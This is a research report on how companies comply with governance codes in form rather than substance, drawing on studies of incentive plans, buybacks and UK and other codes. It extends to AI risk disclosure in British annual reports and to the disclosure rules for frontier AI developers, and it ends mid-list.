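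Ali also reviewed 24 earlier studies from various countries, and their results conflict. Rose found that Danish companies with better governance disclosure had higher returns on assets in 2010. Kaspereit and colleagues found that each additional German recommendation a company followed, out of roughly 80, was associated with a fall of about 0.17 percentage points in the return shareholders required. But Bassen and colleagues found that German companies that complied more had a lower Q in 2005, and Stiglbauer found no benefit from declared compliance in 2007. Most of these studies count compliance and ignore the reasons for departures, so even the favourable ones may show only that investors reward form.

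Mahr and colleagues found that declared compliance had no effect on German companies' share prices in the years after the code appeared in 2002. They also came closest to asking investors directly, by having foreign institutional investors sort companies' published explanations. The investors considered only a small share reasonable. Investors who read explanations may therefore learn to distrust them. Distrusting every departure takes little effort and will usually be right when most explanations are poor. It most hurts the few companies that have a good reason to depart from the code, and they can avoid the harm by complying.

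## What in the firm and in the code encourages box-ticking?

Companies seem most likely to tick boxes when the people who would have to change have the power to avoid it, and when outsiders are unlikely to notice. The best evidence comes from the United States, where researchers could check whether companies carried out policies they had announced. Companies carried out less of what they announced if they had powerful chief executives, or if they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own announced policies.

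There is less evidence about the codes themselves. Long codes and vague subjects probably encourage box-ticking, but the argument for this is based mostly on how much time people have to write and read reports.

### Incentive plans that paid nothing

The idea of decoupling goes back to 1977, when Meyer and Rowan described how schools adopted formal standards that satisfied the government and the local community, while teaching carried on as before. It is hard to test on a large scale because outsiders can see the policy but not the practice. Long-term incentive plans, which give top managers shares or cash only if the company meets its targets over several years, are an exception. A company announces the plan to shareholders, and then either makes awards under it or doesn't.

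*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), which the Thai study of code adoption built on, examined 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. According to Ananchotikul and colleagues, at least 21% of the companies that adopted a plan, and possibly as many as 45%, made no awards under it. In a later article, Westphal and Zajac put the figure at 54% of plans. The first estimate may count companies and the second plans, so it is safest to say that at least a fifth of adoptions, and perhaps half, resulted in no awards.

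One of three things that predicted an empty plan was a chief executive with a lot of influence over the board. Companies with such a chief executive were more likely to adopt a plan but less likely to use it. Powerful chief executives could have blocked the plans if they had simply disliked them, but adopting a plan and leaving it unused pleased shareholders without putting the chief executive's pay at risk.

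Poor performance also made companies more likely to adopt a plan, but not necessarily to use it. A board with bad results presumably needs to show shareholders that it is doing something.

Finally, companies that adopted the plans late made fewer and smaller awards under them. Westphal and Zajac concluded that early adopters wanted the incentives, while later ones may have wanted the legitimacy the plans had by then acquired. If governance codes work the same way, the last companies to declare compliance will tend to comply least in practice, and a rising compliance rate will make the code look more effective than it is.

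*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined share prices at 408 companies and found that investors reacted favourably to new plans even when the company made no awards under them. Unused plans also took the place of reforms that would have constrained the chief executive more, since companies that had them became less likely to make changes such as appointing a separate chair or adding outside directors.

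Investors had some chance to notice when a plan came without awards, because every company in the sample that ever made awards announced the first ones in the same document as the plan. But nobody knew at the time that a plan without awards at the start would never lead to any. The companies' explanations didn't help either. About half said the plan would align managers' interests with those of shareholders, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that these companies' plans were no different from the rest.

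### Buybacks and shared directors

In a share buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors. The board approves the number of shares to buy but usually sets no dates, so a company can announce a buyback and then buy very few. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Buybacks were becoming fashionable, and the companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

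Each year, companies bought on average only 9% of the shares they could still buy under their plans. The researchers combined four signs of a powerful chief executive into one index: long service compared with the other directors, also serving as chair, a board mostly appointed since the chief executive took over, and directors who owned few shares. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought slightly less. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the percentage bought each year.

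Links to other companies mattered more. If a company shared a director with others that had bought none of the shares they had said they would buy, it bought about two percentage points less a year than if those others had bought all of theirs, a difference of more than a fifth of the average. The effect was slightly weaker when two companies shared no director but both had links to the board of the same financial institution. A shared director had a considerably larger effect where the chief executive was especially powerful.

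Westphal and Zajac argue that directors learn from other boards that nothing bad happens when a company ignores its own plan. This lesson carried over from incentive plans to buybacks. Companies bought back less stock if they had left incentive plans unused or shared directors with companies that had. A company's own record of unused plans had almost no correlation with its chief executive's current power, so the pattern was not just another sign of a powerful chief executive.

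Companies that share directors may also be alike in ways the researchers did not measure, such as their attitude to shareholders. The study did control for industry, size, debt, cash flow and share performance.

A more basic objection is that a buyback plan allows a company to buy shares but doesn't commit it to buying them. A company that stops buying because its shares have become expensive is behaving sensibly. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998) found that in 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990, companies bought an average of 74% to 82% of the announced shares within three years, and bought more when the share price had done badly and when they had plenty of cash. Westphal and Zajac's figures imply that companies had bought only about 43% of the shares under their earlier plans. Companies did not yet have to report their purchases every quarter, which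 probably explains part of the difference. The finding about shared directors may well still hold, but the 9% figure shouldn't be read as a measure of insincerity.

Some announcements do look like gestures. Ananchotikul and colleagues cite research by Netter and Mitchell on New York Stock Exchange companies that announced buybacks after the 1987 crash to try to support the market. Most of the companies did not carry them out.

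Pressure from shareholders did not always prevent box-ticking. Companies in which institutional investors held more shares carried out less of their buyback plans. Westphal and Zajac suggest that institutions press companies to adopt such policies but care mainly about the formal signs of good governance. But in Italy, institutions that attended shareholder meetings seemed to help, so the effect may depend on whether investors follow up.

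The source of the pressure may matter too. Ananchotikul and colleagues summarise a survey by Stevens and colleagues, who asked senior financial executives how much they used their company's ethics code in strategic decisions. Executives reported using the code more when pressure came from customers, suppliers, banks, competitors or shareholders than when it came from regulators or campaigners. They were describing their own conduct, but the result makes sense, since a customer who loses trust can take business elsewhere at once.

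### Copying when the right answer is unclear

Boards often do not know what would satisfy a provision. If a code asks a company to describe its culture or its approach to succession, there is no obvious standard to meet, and a poor answer could attract criticism. The easiest solution is to write something similar to a respected company's statement, because if investors accepted that statement, they will probably accept one like it.

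Copying need not be cynical. The first company may have thought hard about its arrangements and described them well, and the tenth can then adopt the same committee and much the same wording without having had the problem the committee was meant to solve. This is one way to interpret the behaviour of the late adopters of incentive plans, and it fits the smaller Australian company that was glad to borrow wording from companies that had already reported.

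Copying also protects companies from criticism. A journalist can single out one company for an empty statement, but if a hundred companies make the same statement, it becomes normal practice. A board that writes something unusual gives up this protection, even if its statement is more informative.

Investors may also imitate each other. Westphal and Zajac point out that an investor who suspects a new policy is empty still has to guess how everyone else will react. If similar announcements have raised share prices before, the investor may buy anyway, which pushes the price up again. Firms can therefore keep benefiting from announcing empty policies even when some investors recognize them as empty. In a separate study of buybacks, the researchers found no sign that the market reacted less favorably to buyback announcements as evidence accumulated that firms were not carrying out their plans.

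### Long codes and long reports

The complaint that Britain's growing code produced boilerplate is plausible, because directors' time does not increase with the number of provisions. If a board can spend six hours a year on its governance statement, it has nearly twenty minutes for each of the Cadbury code's nineteen items but only six minutes for each of the sixty or so elements that came later. A company secretary can use standard text for whatever the board doesn't have time to consider.

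As reports grow longer, readers are less likely to check any particular statement, and firms benefit less from writing it carefully. Research by Dyer and colleagues, cited in *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), found that American annual reports have become both longer and more repetitive.

This doesn't show that a shorter code would produce better reporting. Comparing countries would not settle the question, because those with long codes also differ from the others in ownership, law and enforcement. A short code may also consist of broad principles, like the one for smaller British companies, and so be harder to check. A long code encourages boilerplate because each provision gets less attention. But a code-writer who shortens it can easily make it vaguer, which also encourages boilerplate because false or empty statements become harder to refute.

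### A new risk in British annual reports

Artificial intelligence is a useful case because in 2020 companies had little to say about its risks and no standard way to describe them. The British code has no provision on discussing AI, but company law requires companies to describe their principal risks, and official guidance says the descriptions should be specific to the company.

Jaworski and Sutton examined 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British companies, published from 2020 to early 2026. A keyword search picked out 24,189 passages about AI. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted them by whether the company was describing its use of AI, a risk, a supplier or actual harm, and rated how substantive the first three kinds were:

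- **Boilerplate** could appear in any report. Their example is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".
- **Moderate** passages name a particular area, such as regulation, but do not explain how the risk would arise or what the company is doing about it.
- **Substantive** passages do both. A company might say that it has set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a certain date.

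Mentions of AI risk rose very quickly:

| Year of publication | Reports mentioning AI risk | Reports with substantive disclosure of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The gap between the two columns grew from 2.5 to 36.9 percentage points. But substantive disclosure grew almost as fast as mentions, about fourteenfold compared with fifteenfold. Since 2023, about a tenth of the reports that mention AI risk have been substantive. The average quality of disclosure has therefore stayed low, rather than fallen, while the quantity has grown sharply.

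In 2025, disclosure was moderate in 78.5% of the reports that mentioned AI risk and pure boilerplate in only about 11%. The typical company named an area of risk but did not say what it was doing about it.

Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received, so a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counts as moderate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage about AI risk is therefore at least the reported 4.3%, and probably higher.

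They checked the sorting against 474 passages from large companies' reports, all labelled by a single person. The model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct. The ratings of substance are less certain, because the line between moderate and substantive is a matter of judgement. The broad trend is probably sound, but small differences between years or industries may not be.

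Jaworski and Sutton offer four explanations, which could all be partly true. Annual reports may be a poor place to look for detail, because companies write cautiously in them. Companies may not yet have worked out how to manage the risks, and so have nothing specific to report. They may mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Or they may know more than they say, and fear that details would expose them to lawsuits or alarm investors.

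The same data help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. When companies described how they used AI, about a third of reports were substantive, three times the rate for descriptions of risk. Annual reports evidently have room for concrete statements about AI, which counts against the first explanation. Companies are more forthcoming when the news is good, as we would expect if they feared lawsuits or investors' reactions. But a company also knows more about software it has installed than about a risk that has not materialised, so inexperience would produce the same difference.

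If inexperience were the main cause, quality should improve as companies learn. The steady tenth does not rule out such improvement, because many companies mentioned AI risk for the first time in 2024 or 2025, and their first attempts could hide progress among more experienced companies. Following the same companies from year to year would show whether they improve.

After checking by hand, Jaworski and Sutton found only four annual reports in the whole collection that described an incident caused by AI. Shareholders therefore could not use annual reports to test whether a company's account of its risks was realistic. The count is a poor measure of how often incidents occur, because companies may report them elsewhere or not at all.

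In 2025, 57.8% of the reports published by main-market companies mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% of those published by AIM companies. Saying nothing about AI risk is not box-ticking. A small company that doesn't mention AI may have overlooked a serious risk or may have none to report.

### What each choice costs

A simple model shows how these influences could combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a company is deciding what to do about one provision and has three choices:

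- It can comply in substance, at a cost of S.
- It can comply in form only. The paperwork costs F, and there is a chance p that someone exposes the company, which would then lose L. The expected cost is F + pL.
- It can depart from the provision and explain why. Writing the explanation costs E, and investors impose a penalty D for departing, so the cost is E + D.

Let S = 100, F = 20, p = 0.1, L = 300, E = 10 and D = 60. The table gives the cost of each choice with these values, and then with either p or D changed.

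| Choice | Starting case | Exposure more likely (p = 0.3) | Smaller penalty for departing (D = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply in substance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Comply in form only | **50** | 110 | 50 |
| Depart and explain | 70 | **70** | **20** |

At first the company ticks the box. It would switch to an honest explanation if the chance of exposure rose above one in six, or if the penalty for departing fell below 40. Neither change would make it comply in substance, because explaining would still leave it better off. That may be the right result, since S could be high because the provision does not suit the company.

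Now suppose investors are harsher and D is 100. If the chance of exposure is still 0.1, the company keeps ticking the box. If it is 0.3, real compliance costs least, at 100, compared with 110 for each of the other choices. Investors who punish every departure therefore get real compliance only if somebody also checks for it, and they then get it even from companies that would be better off with a different arrangement.

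A longer code can lower p, the chance that an empty claim is exposed. If a reader has time to check ten provisions, chosen at random, and catches 60% of the empty claims among them, each empty claim has a 0.3 chance of exposure in a code of twenty provisions and a 0.1 chance in a code of sixty. In this example, tripling the length of the code is enough to make a firm tick the box instead of explaining honestly.

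Copying lowers F, because borrowed text takes almost no effort to produce. A director who has watched another company ignore its own policy will probably expect a low p. L also falls if everyone else is ticking the same box, because exposure is then less embarrassing.

The model's main weakness is that it treats the company as a single decision-maker that carefully weighs costs. In the incentive plans, the chief executive would have borne much of the cost of real compliance, while shareholders would have borne much of the loss from exposure. A chief executive who controls the board will weigh personal costs rather than the company's, and may tick the box even when complying would be better for shareholders. Some box-ticking also happens without anyone deciding to do it, because head office may adopt a policy in good faith and never find out that nobody further down has changed anything.

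There is some evidence on what happens when p rises. From January 2004, American companies had to report every quarter how many of their own shares they had bought. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, followed the 365 buyback programmes that companies announced that year. Companies were more likely to complete their buybacks than before the rule, and completed them sooner. Some may have started keeping promises they would once have broken, while others may have stopped making promises they did not intend to keep. Either would be an improvement. But the study compares two periods, and companies may have bought more for unrelated reasons, such as having more cash.

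The number of shares a company has bought is easy to count, but most governance provisions aim at something harder to measure. Closer checking may then only get companies to carry out a provision, without achieving its purpose. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, review research on organisations that fail in this way. They argue that this has become the more likely failure as monitoring has increased, because organisations now feel compelled to put into practice policies they once adopted only for show. One of their examples is the British police, who introduced part-time working but gained only slightly more part-time posts.

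The boardroom equivalent is hollow compliance, such as appointing a separate chair who defers to the chief executive. Raising p in the model discourages untrue claims, but it does not affect hollow compliance unless the checker can see how the board behaves.

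## Which remedies have reduced box-ticking?

No remedy has clearly reduced box-ticking in general, but one provision in the British code seems to have changed what companies do. It says that executives' pensions should be aligned with those of other staff, which anyone can check, and nearly all large companies now comply. Rewriting the rest of the code has had little visible effect. Researchers have studied two other remedies, requiring companies to explain how they apply every principle and requiring an outside certificate of compliance, but neither study measured whether companies' conduct improved. The cases for a stronger regulator, for compulsory provisions and for a code without provisions rest mainly on argument rather than evidence.

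### Adding to the code, 1998 to 2016

The Hampel Committee's split between principles and provisions did not stop companies treating the code as a checklist. In 2003 Derek Higgs, who had reviewed the role of non-executive directors, proposed new provisions that boards complained were too prescriptive. The drafters turned some of them into "supporting principles", a layer between the broad principles and the detailed provisions. According to Reddy, the drafters expected companies to follow the spirit of these softer principles and hoped that having fewer provisions would reduce box-ticking.

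But companies also had to describe how they applied the supporting principles, which brought the total to more than sixty elements and increased boilerplate. The FRC dropped this reporting duty in 2008 but kept the supporting principles in the code for another ten years.

The FRC tried again in 2010. To attack "the fungus of 'boiler-plate'", it added principles, tied them more closely to the provisions and urged each chair to write a personal statement on how the board had applied the principles on leadership and effectiveness. Yet Reddy found that the FRC criticised box-ticking, or something close to it, in its reviews every year from 2011 to 2016. By then the code had 18 principles, 55 provisions and 27 paragraphs of supporting principles.

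The grades that Shrives and Brennan gave to explanations from 2004/5 and 2011/12 broadly support the regulator's complaints, which are not themselves measurements. Companies made their explanations easier to find, but not more specific.

### The shorter code of 2018

In 2018 the FRC cut the code to 41 provisions, moved much of the detail into separate guidance and abolished the supporting principles. It wanted boards to think about the principles instead of working through a list. It also removed an exemption that had let companies outside the FTSE 350 have only two independent directors, while larger companies needed independent directors to make up half the board. Reddy thought this was a mistake, because a small company might now appoint directors it did not need just to avoid explaining why it had not complied.

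If the shorter code had made boards more willing to depart from provisions, fewer companies should have declared full compliance. The table combines Grant Thornton's series for the FTSE 350 with the FRC's series for its samples of 100 companies of all sizes.

| Year of review | FTSE 350 companies declaring full compliance | Companies in the FRC's sample declaring no departure |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50% | |
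| 2017 | 66% | |
| 2022 | | 27% |
| 2023 | | 37% |
| 2024 | 65% | 72% |
| 2025 | 69% | 75% |
| 2026 | | 61% |

Among large companies, declared compliance was about the same in 2024 as in 2017. The FRC's figures start too late for a comparison with compliance under the old code. Its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributed that year's fall in departures from the code mainly to more companies complying on pensions.

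The increase in departures in 2026, from 25 companies to 39, is harder to interpret because the code also changed that year. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between two random samples of 100 only about one time in thirty, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. Macfarlanes reports that the FRC considered the figure broadly consistent with a longer-term pattern of about a third of companies, although the figures for 2022 and 2023 were about twice that.

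There is even less evidence on the quality of explanations. The FRC has counted good explanations only once, in the first annual reports under the 2018 code, and found four for 74 departures. The new code therefore did not immediately make good explanations common.

Reporting on the principles themselves has had mixed reviews. The FRC's 2025 review found that reporting on subjects such as purpose and culture had become clearer over five years. But most companies gave no insight into what their directors did to promote the culture they wanted, even though a principle requires them to promote it. Grant Thornton's *Corporate Governance Review 2025* (2025) found that 96% of FTSE 350 companies stated a purpose, but only 16% gave any measure of whether they were achieving it.

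### Pensions and clawback

The pension provision was new in 2018. In 2020, about 69 of the 100 companies in the FRC's sample departed from it. By 2025, only three declared a departure. Declarations alone would be weak evidence, since many companies had previously departed from the provision without saying so, but Grant Thornton, which checks 267 items in each company's report, also describes alignment as almost universal.

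Several things probably helped. The provision concerns a number that companies publish, so a false claim is easy to expose. Shareholders have had a binding vote on directors' pay policy since 2013 and could punish a company that refused to comply. Old contracts also expired. Following this provision to the letter also achieves its purpose, so there is little room for hollow compliance.

A clawback clause lets a company recover a bonus it has already paid, for example after misconduct comes to light. Reddy reports that 91% of FTSE 350 companies had such arrangements in 2017 but that no company had ever used them. When the construction company Carillion collapsed, its clause was too narrow to recover the bonuses it had paid its executives the year before. The 2024 code strengthened the provisions on clawback and on "malus", which means withholding a bonus before it is paid. Macfarlanes reports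 that in the FRC's 2026 sample, all but one company had these arrangements, 84% disclosed when they could apply them, and one reported using them.

Some companies may have had no reason to claw anything back, but counting clawback clauses doesn't show whether a board would enforce one against its own chief executive.

### The declaration on internal controls

The main addition in the 2024 code is Provision 29. It requires the board to review the company's internal controls at least once a year, describe in the annual report how it did so and declare whether the material financial, operational, reporting and compliance controls were effective. According to Macfarlanes, the provision is largely seen as Britain's answer to the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act and has in effect replaced a plan to require a similar statement by law.

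The provision applies to financial years starting in 2026, so the first declarations will appear in 2027 and there are no results yet. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) notes that 92 of the 100 companies in the FRC's latest sample reported some preparation, and that several companies had already disclosed weaknesses in their controls. Those disclosures are a good sign, because a company that only wanted to look compliant would not have made them.

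A declaration of this kind should discourage empty claims by making them more embarrassing when something goes wrong. According to Macfarlanes, some companies worry that a cyberattack could cast doubt on an earlier declaration, and the FRC has told them that a declaration is no guarantee against future incidents. It has also told them not to disclose the specific technical controls they use, which is sensible for security but leaves readers with less to check.

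An earlier British attempt at a similar statement had discouraging results. From 2014 the code included a provision for boards to publish a "viability statement" on the company's longer-term prospects. Reddy reports that all but one FTSE 350 company published one in 2017, but 51% of those companies gave little or no insight into how they would cope with their main risks. Carillion included a viability statement in its last annual report before it went into liquidation.

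The American experience is more encouraging but not directly comparable, because the American law requires outside auditors to certify the controls at many companies, while Provision 29 leaves the assessment to the board.

### Explaining every principle

Under "apply and explain", a company must describe how it applies each principle, whether or not it departs from any detailed guidance. Because every company has to explain, doing so no longer looks like admitting a failure. Mauritius adopted this approach after companies had followed its earlier comply-or-explain code selectively. Its new code, which has eight principles, took effect in July 2017.

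*Exploring The Quality Of Corporate Governance Disclosure* examines the results in 86 annual reports by listed companies, 47 for 2018–19 and 39 for 2019–20. It checks the reports for 97 items, such as an audit committee's terms of reference and its members' attendance. A company got a point for disclosing an item or explaining its absence.

The best report covered 78 of the 97 items and the worst covered 18. The average was about 57 in both years. Scores did not differ significantly between larger and smaller companies. Companies were best at describing the board's structure and worst on subjects such as audit and the appointment of directors.

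In the first year, fewer than 40% of companies both organised their explanations by principle and made clear whether they had applied the whole code. By the second year, nearly two in five scattered their explanations around the annual report. The researchers suggest this happened because the old code had required a corporate governance report, whereas the new one only asked for explanations somewhere in the annual report.

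Some companies did explain themselves well. Lux Island Resorts had only one executive director, and said this followed the separation of its hotels from the company that managed them and that it was considering appointing a second. However, the researchers concluded that the new approach had not yet delivered its promised benefits.

The study shows that companies can respond to "apply and explain" with very thin reporting, but it doesn't show whether reporting got better or worse, because the researchers did not score reports under the old code in the same way. Their index also counts items, so a company could score well by publishing many routine facts. Britain has in effect had the same rule for its principles since the Hampel reforms, and complaints about boilerplate there also suggest that companies can respond to it with thin reporting.

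### Outside certification

Another remedy is to require someone outside the company to verify its claims. Bangladesh introduced a comply-or-explain code in 2006. Companies reported high compliance, but researchers found through interviews and surveys that many did not follow the code in practice. In 2012 the regulator required every listed company to obtain a certificate of compliance from an independent professional firm and publish it beside a checklist of the provisions. If a company fails to supply the certificate, the regulator investigates and can take action.

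Sobhan, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Does certification of corporate governance compliance pay off?*, studied 114 non-financial companies from 2006 to 2017, using 1,110 annual observations. They measured how highly investors valued each company with Tobin's Q. In their regression, certification was associated with an increase of 1.48 in Q, when the average over the whole period was only 1.83. They concluded that investors valued the certificates.

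That estimate is too large to be credible as the effect of a certificate. Without adjustment, the average Q was only 0.14 higher after 2012 than before, and the median was slightly lower. The requirement applied to every company at once, so there was no uncertified group for comparison. The regression also included a separate effect for each year, so it cannot distinguish the certificate from anything else that changed the market in 2012, such as the code itself becoming compulsory.

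Sobhan and colleagues' comparison between certifiers avoids some of these problems. A company could choose as its certifier either an accounting firm or a firm of chartered secretaries, who specialise in how boards work. Only about one in eight observations involved chartered secretaries. Their clients had a Q about 0.3 higher than the accounting firms' clients. Investors may value the specialists' knowledge, but the companies that chose them were larger and more profitable, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

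The link between certification and value was weaker at family companies, which made up about two thirds of the sample. Sobhan and colleagues suggest that investors trust these companies' certificates less because family companies have a reputation for getting round governance rules. If so, certification did less to reassure investors about the companies whose claims they had more reason to doubt.

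None of this shows whether certified companies followed the code more closely. Repeating the earlier interviews would be a better test. A certificate is useful only if the certifier is willing to refuse one, and companies choose their own certifiers. British auditors reviewed compliance statements for years without raising a concern in any of the reports that Shrives and Brennan studied, though the auditors' task was much narrower than a certifier's.

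### A regulator that judges the statements

A regulator does not depend on the company for its fees. *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes* (Keay, 2014) considers whether a regulator, instead of shareholders and the market, should decide whether companies really comply and whether their explanations are adequate.

The case for letting a regulator check facts is much stronger than the case for letting it judge a company's reasons. Checking whether a chair has served for more than nine years takes a few minutes and does not reduce the company's flexibility. Deciding whether the company had a good enough reason to keep that chair means second-guessing the board, and companies might then write whatever the regulator had accepted before.

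Keay's article is a legal analysis and does not test such a regulator. The nearest British evidence again concerns pensions. After the FRC criticised unsupported claims of full compliance in 2020, more of the companies that had not aligned pensions admitted non-compliance the following year, though over half still did not. The criticism may have prompted this, or companies may have understood the provision better in its second year.

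The FRC has also tried to change investors' behaviour. In March 2026 it issued guidance asking shareholders and proxy advisers not to favour strict compliance, and to allow for well-explained departures in their voting policies. This addresses a real cause of box-ticking, but it is only a request. Most of the annual reports in the 2026 review would have been finished or nearly finished when the guidance appeared, so the rise in declared departures is not evidence that the guidance worked.

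### Compulsory rules or principles alone

Reddy wants to abolish the code's provisions. He would turn a few into compulsory rules and delete the rest or move them into guidance. Companies would then be left to explain how they apply the principles.

He would make a provision compulsory if nearly every company follows it and the regulator plainly expects them to. His main example is the annual re-election of directors. The listing rules would require it except in unusual circumstances, which the company would have to explain. He argues that provisions like this encourage companies to treat the whole code as mandatory. He would also make routine disclosures compulsory, because companies ignore them too easily. In 2017, 22% of FTSE 350 companies claimed full compliance but left out a required description of what they had done to understand major shareholders' views.

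Mandatory disclosure probably works better for facts than for descriptions. American companies completed more of their share buybacks after they had to report their purchases every quarter. British law requires companies to describe their principal risks, yet only about a tenth of the reports that mention AI risk contain anything substantive about it.

Not all regulators are moving towards compulsion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had planned to make one of two new sustainability reporting standards compulsory for listed companies. Macfarlanes reports that, after consulting, it put both on a comply-or-explain basis from 2027.

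Reddy would delete other provisions because they are too vague to check. One is that boards should manage conflicts of interest, and no board would admit failing to do so. He would also delete the provision on separating the posts of chair and chief executive. Only about 3% of FTSE 350 companies departed from it in 2017, and he doubts that many would recombine the posts if it were gone. The Cadbury code had not strictly required separation, yet studies found that between 70% and 86% of companies had separated the posts within a few years.

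Reddy argues that proxy advisers would find their checklists harder to justify if the code had no provisions to copy, because they take much of the content from it. In Britain, Glass Lewis expected at least half the board to be independent and counted nine years' service against a director's independence, as the code does. In the United States, it expected two thirds and set no nine-year limit. Reddy admits that the change would take time and that the guidance could become a new checklist.

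His proposal would reduce one kind of box-ticking, because a company cannot falsely claim to follow a provision that no longer exists. But removing provisions would not improve the company's board, and it would leave readers with fewer specific claims to check. The Mauritian reports suggest that many companies would disclose very little in place of those claims.

The pension provision also fits poorly with his argument. Reddy thought it unnecessary because shareholders could already vote on pay and would press boards to act anyway. He may have been right about the pressure, but most companies had not aligned their executives' pensions when the provision took effect. Within about six years, nearly all had. He does accept that detailed provisions are useful in developing markets, where companies have not yet agreed on what good practice is.

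## What do frontier AI developers have to disclose, and what is voluntary?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, now have to disclose a fair amount about safety, but they decide much of what the disclosures contain. Since January 2026, California has required the largest of them to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a model report summarising its risks. The European Union asks for more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator rather than the public.

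None of these arrangements is "comply or explain" in the British sense. The EU's comes closest, because a developer can either follow a published code or show the regulator that it meets the law in another way.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | The public, with exceptions |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary | The public |
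| White House accord | Voluntary | Mainly the company's own board |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is compulsory; the code is one way to meet it | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| California's SB 53 | Compulsory | The public, and the state for incidents and internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compulsory from January 2027 | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Compulsory from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much as in California, plus audit results |

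### Promises without a rule behind them

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Others joined later, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the total at 20.

The main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's online collection of AI policies, each company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it planned to keep risks below them. If it could not keep risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

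The companies also promised to be open about how they carried all this out, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself what is disproportionate. It should still give trusted outsiders, such as its home government, the information it withholds from the public, "as appropriate". If it changes its approach, it should say so publicly and give reasons.

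That last promise is a duty to explain, but nobody can enforce it. The commitments are like the Cadbury code before the stock exchange attached a listing rule to it. By the end of 2025, about a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework, and the commitments include no provision for the others to explain why they hadn't.

The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework for a process that the G7 countries began in 2023. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

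The newest voluntary arrangement is a US accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six AI companies signed, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers, none of which involves public disclosure: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves.

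Federal testing before release is voluntary too. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreements to let a government centre evaluate their models in advance. These evaluations may well give officials better information than any published report, but outsiders can't use them to check what the companies say.

### Follow the code or show another way

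The EU's AI Act sets legally binding safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models. With some exceptions, these duties apply to companies that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model for the European market. The Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, according to a summary of frontier AI laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Meta declined to sign.

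A developer that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. This is a good deal stricter than "comply or explain", which lets a British company depart from a provision and put nothing in its place, provided it gives a reason. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to meet the requirements of the Act. The Commission also judges whether Meta's alternative is adequate, whereas British companies answer to their shareholders. The EU arrangement is closer to oversight by the stronger regulator that Keay considered for corporate governance.

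The other big difference is who sees the disclosures. A signatory gives its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Before releasing a model in the EU, it also submits a report that describes the model, analyses its risks, justifies accepting them and documents any outside evaluation. It has to publish summaries only if, and as far as, they are needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The public may therefore never see a developer's full case for releasing a model, or Meta's case for its alternative, whereas shareholders can read a British company's explanation even when it is a bad one.

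The code is more specific than the Seoul commitments about how developers should test. It says evaluators should have adequate access to the model and recommends giving them at least twenty business days. Developers should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new model, but do not have to if they consider it "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

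### California's SB 53

California's law requires more disclosure to the public. According to the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish:

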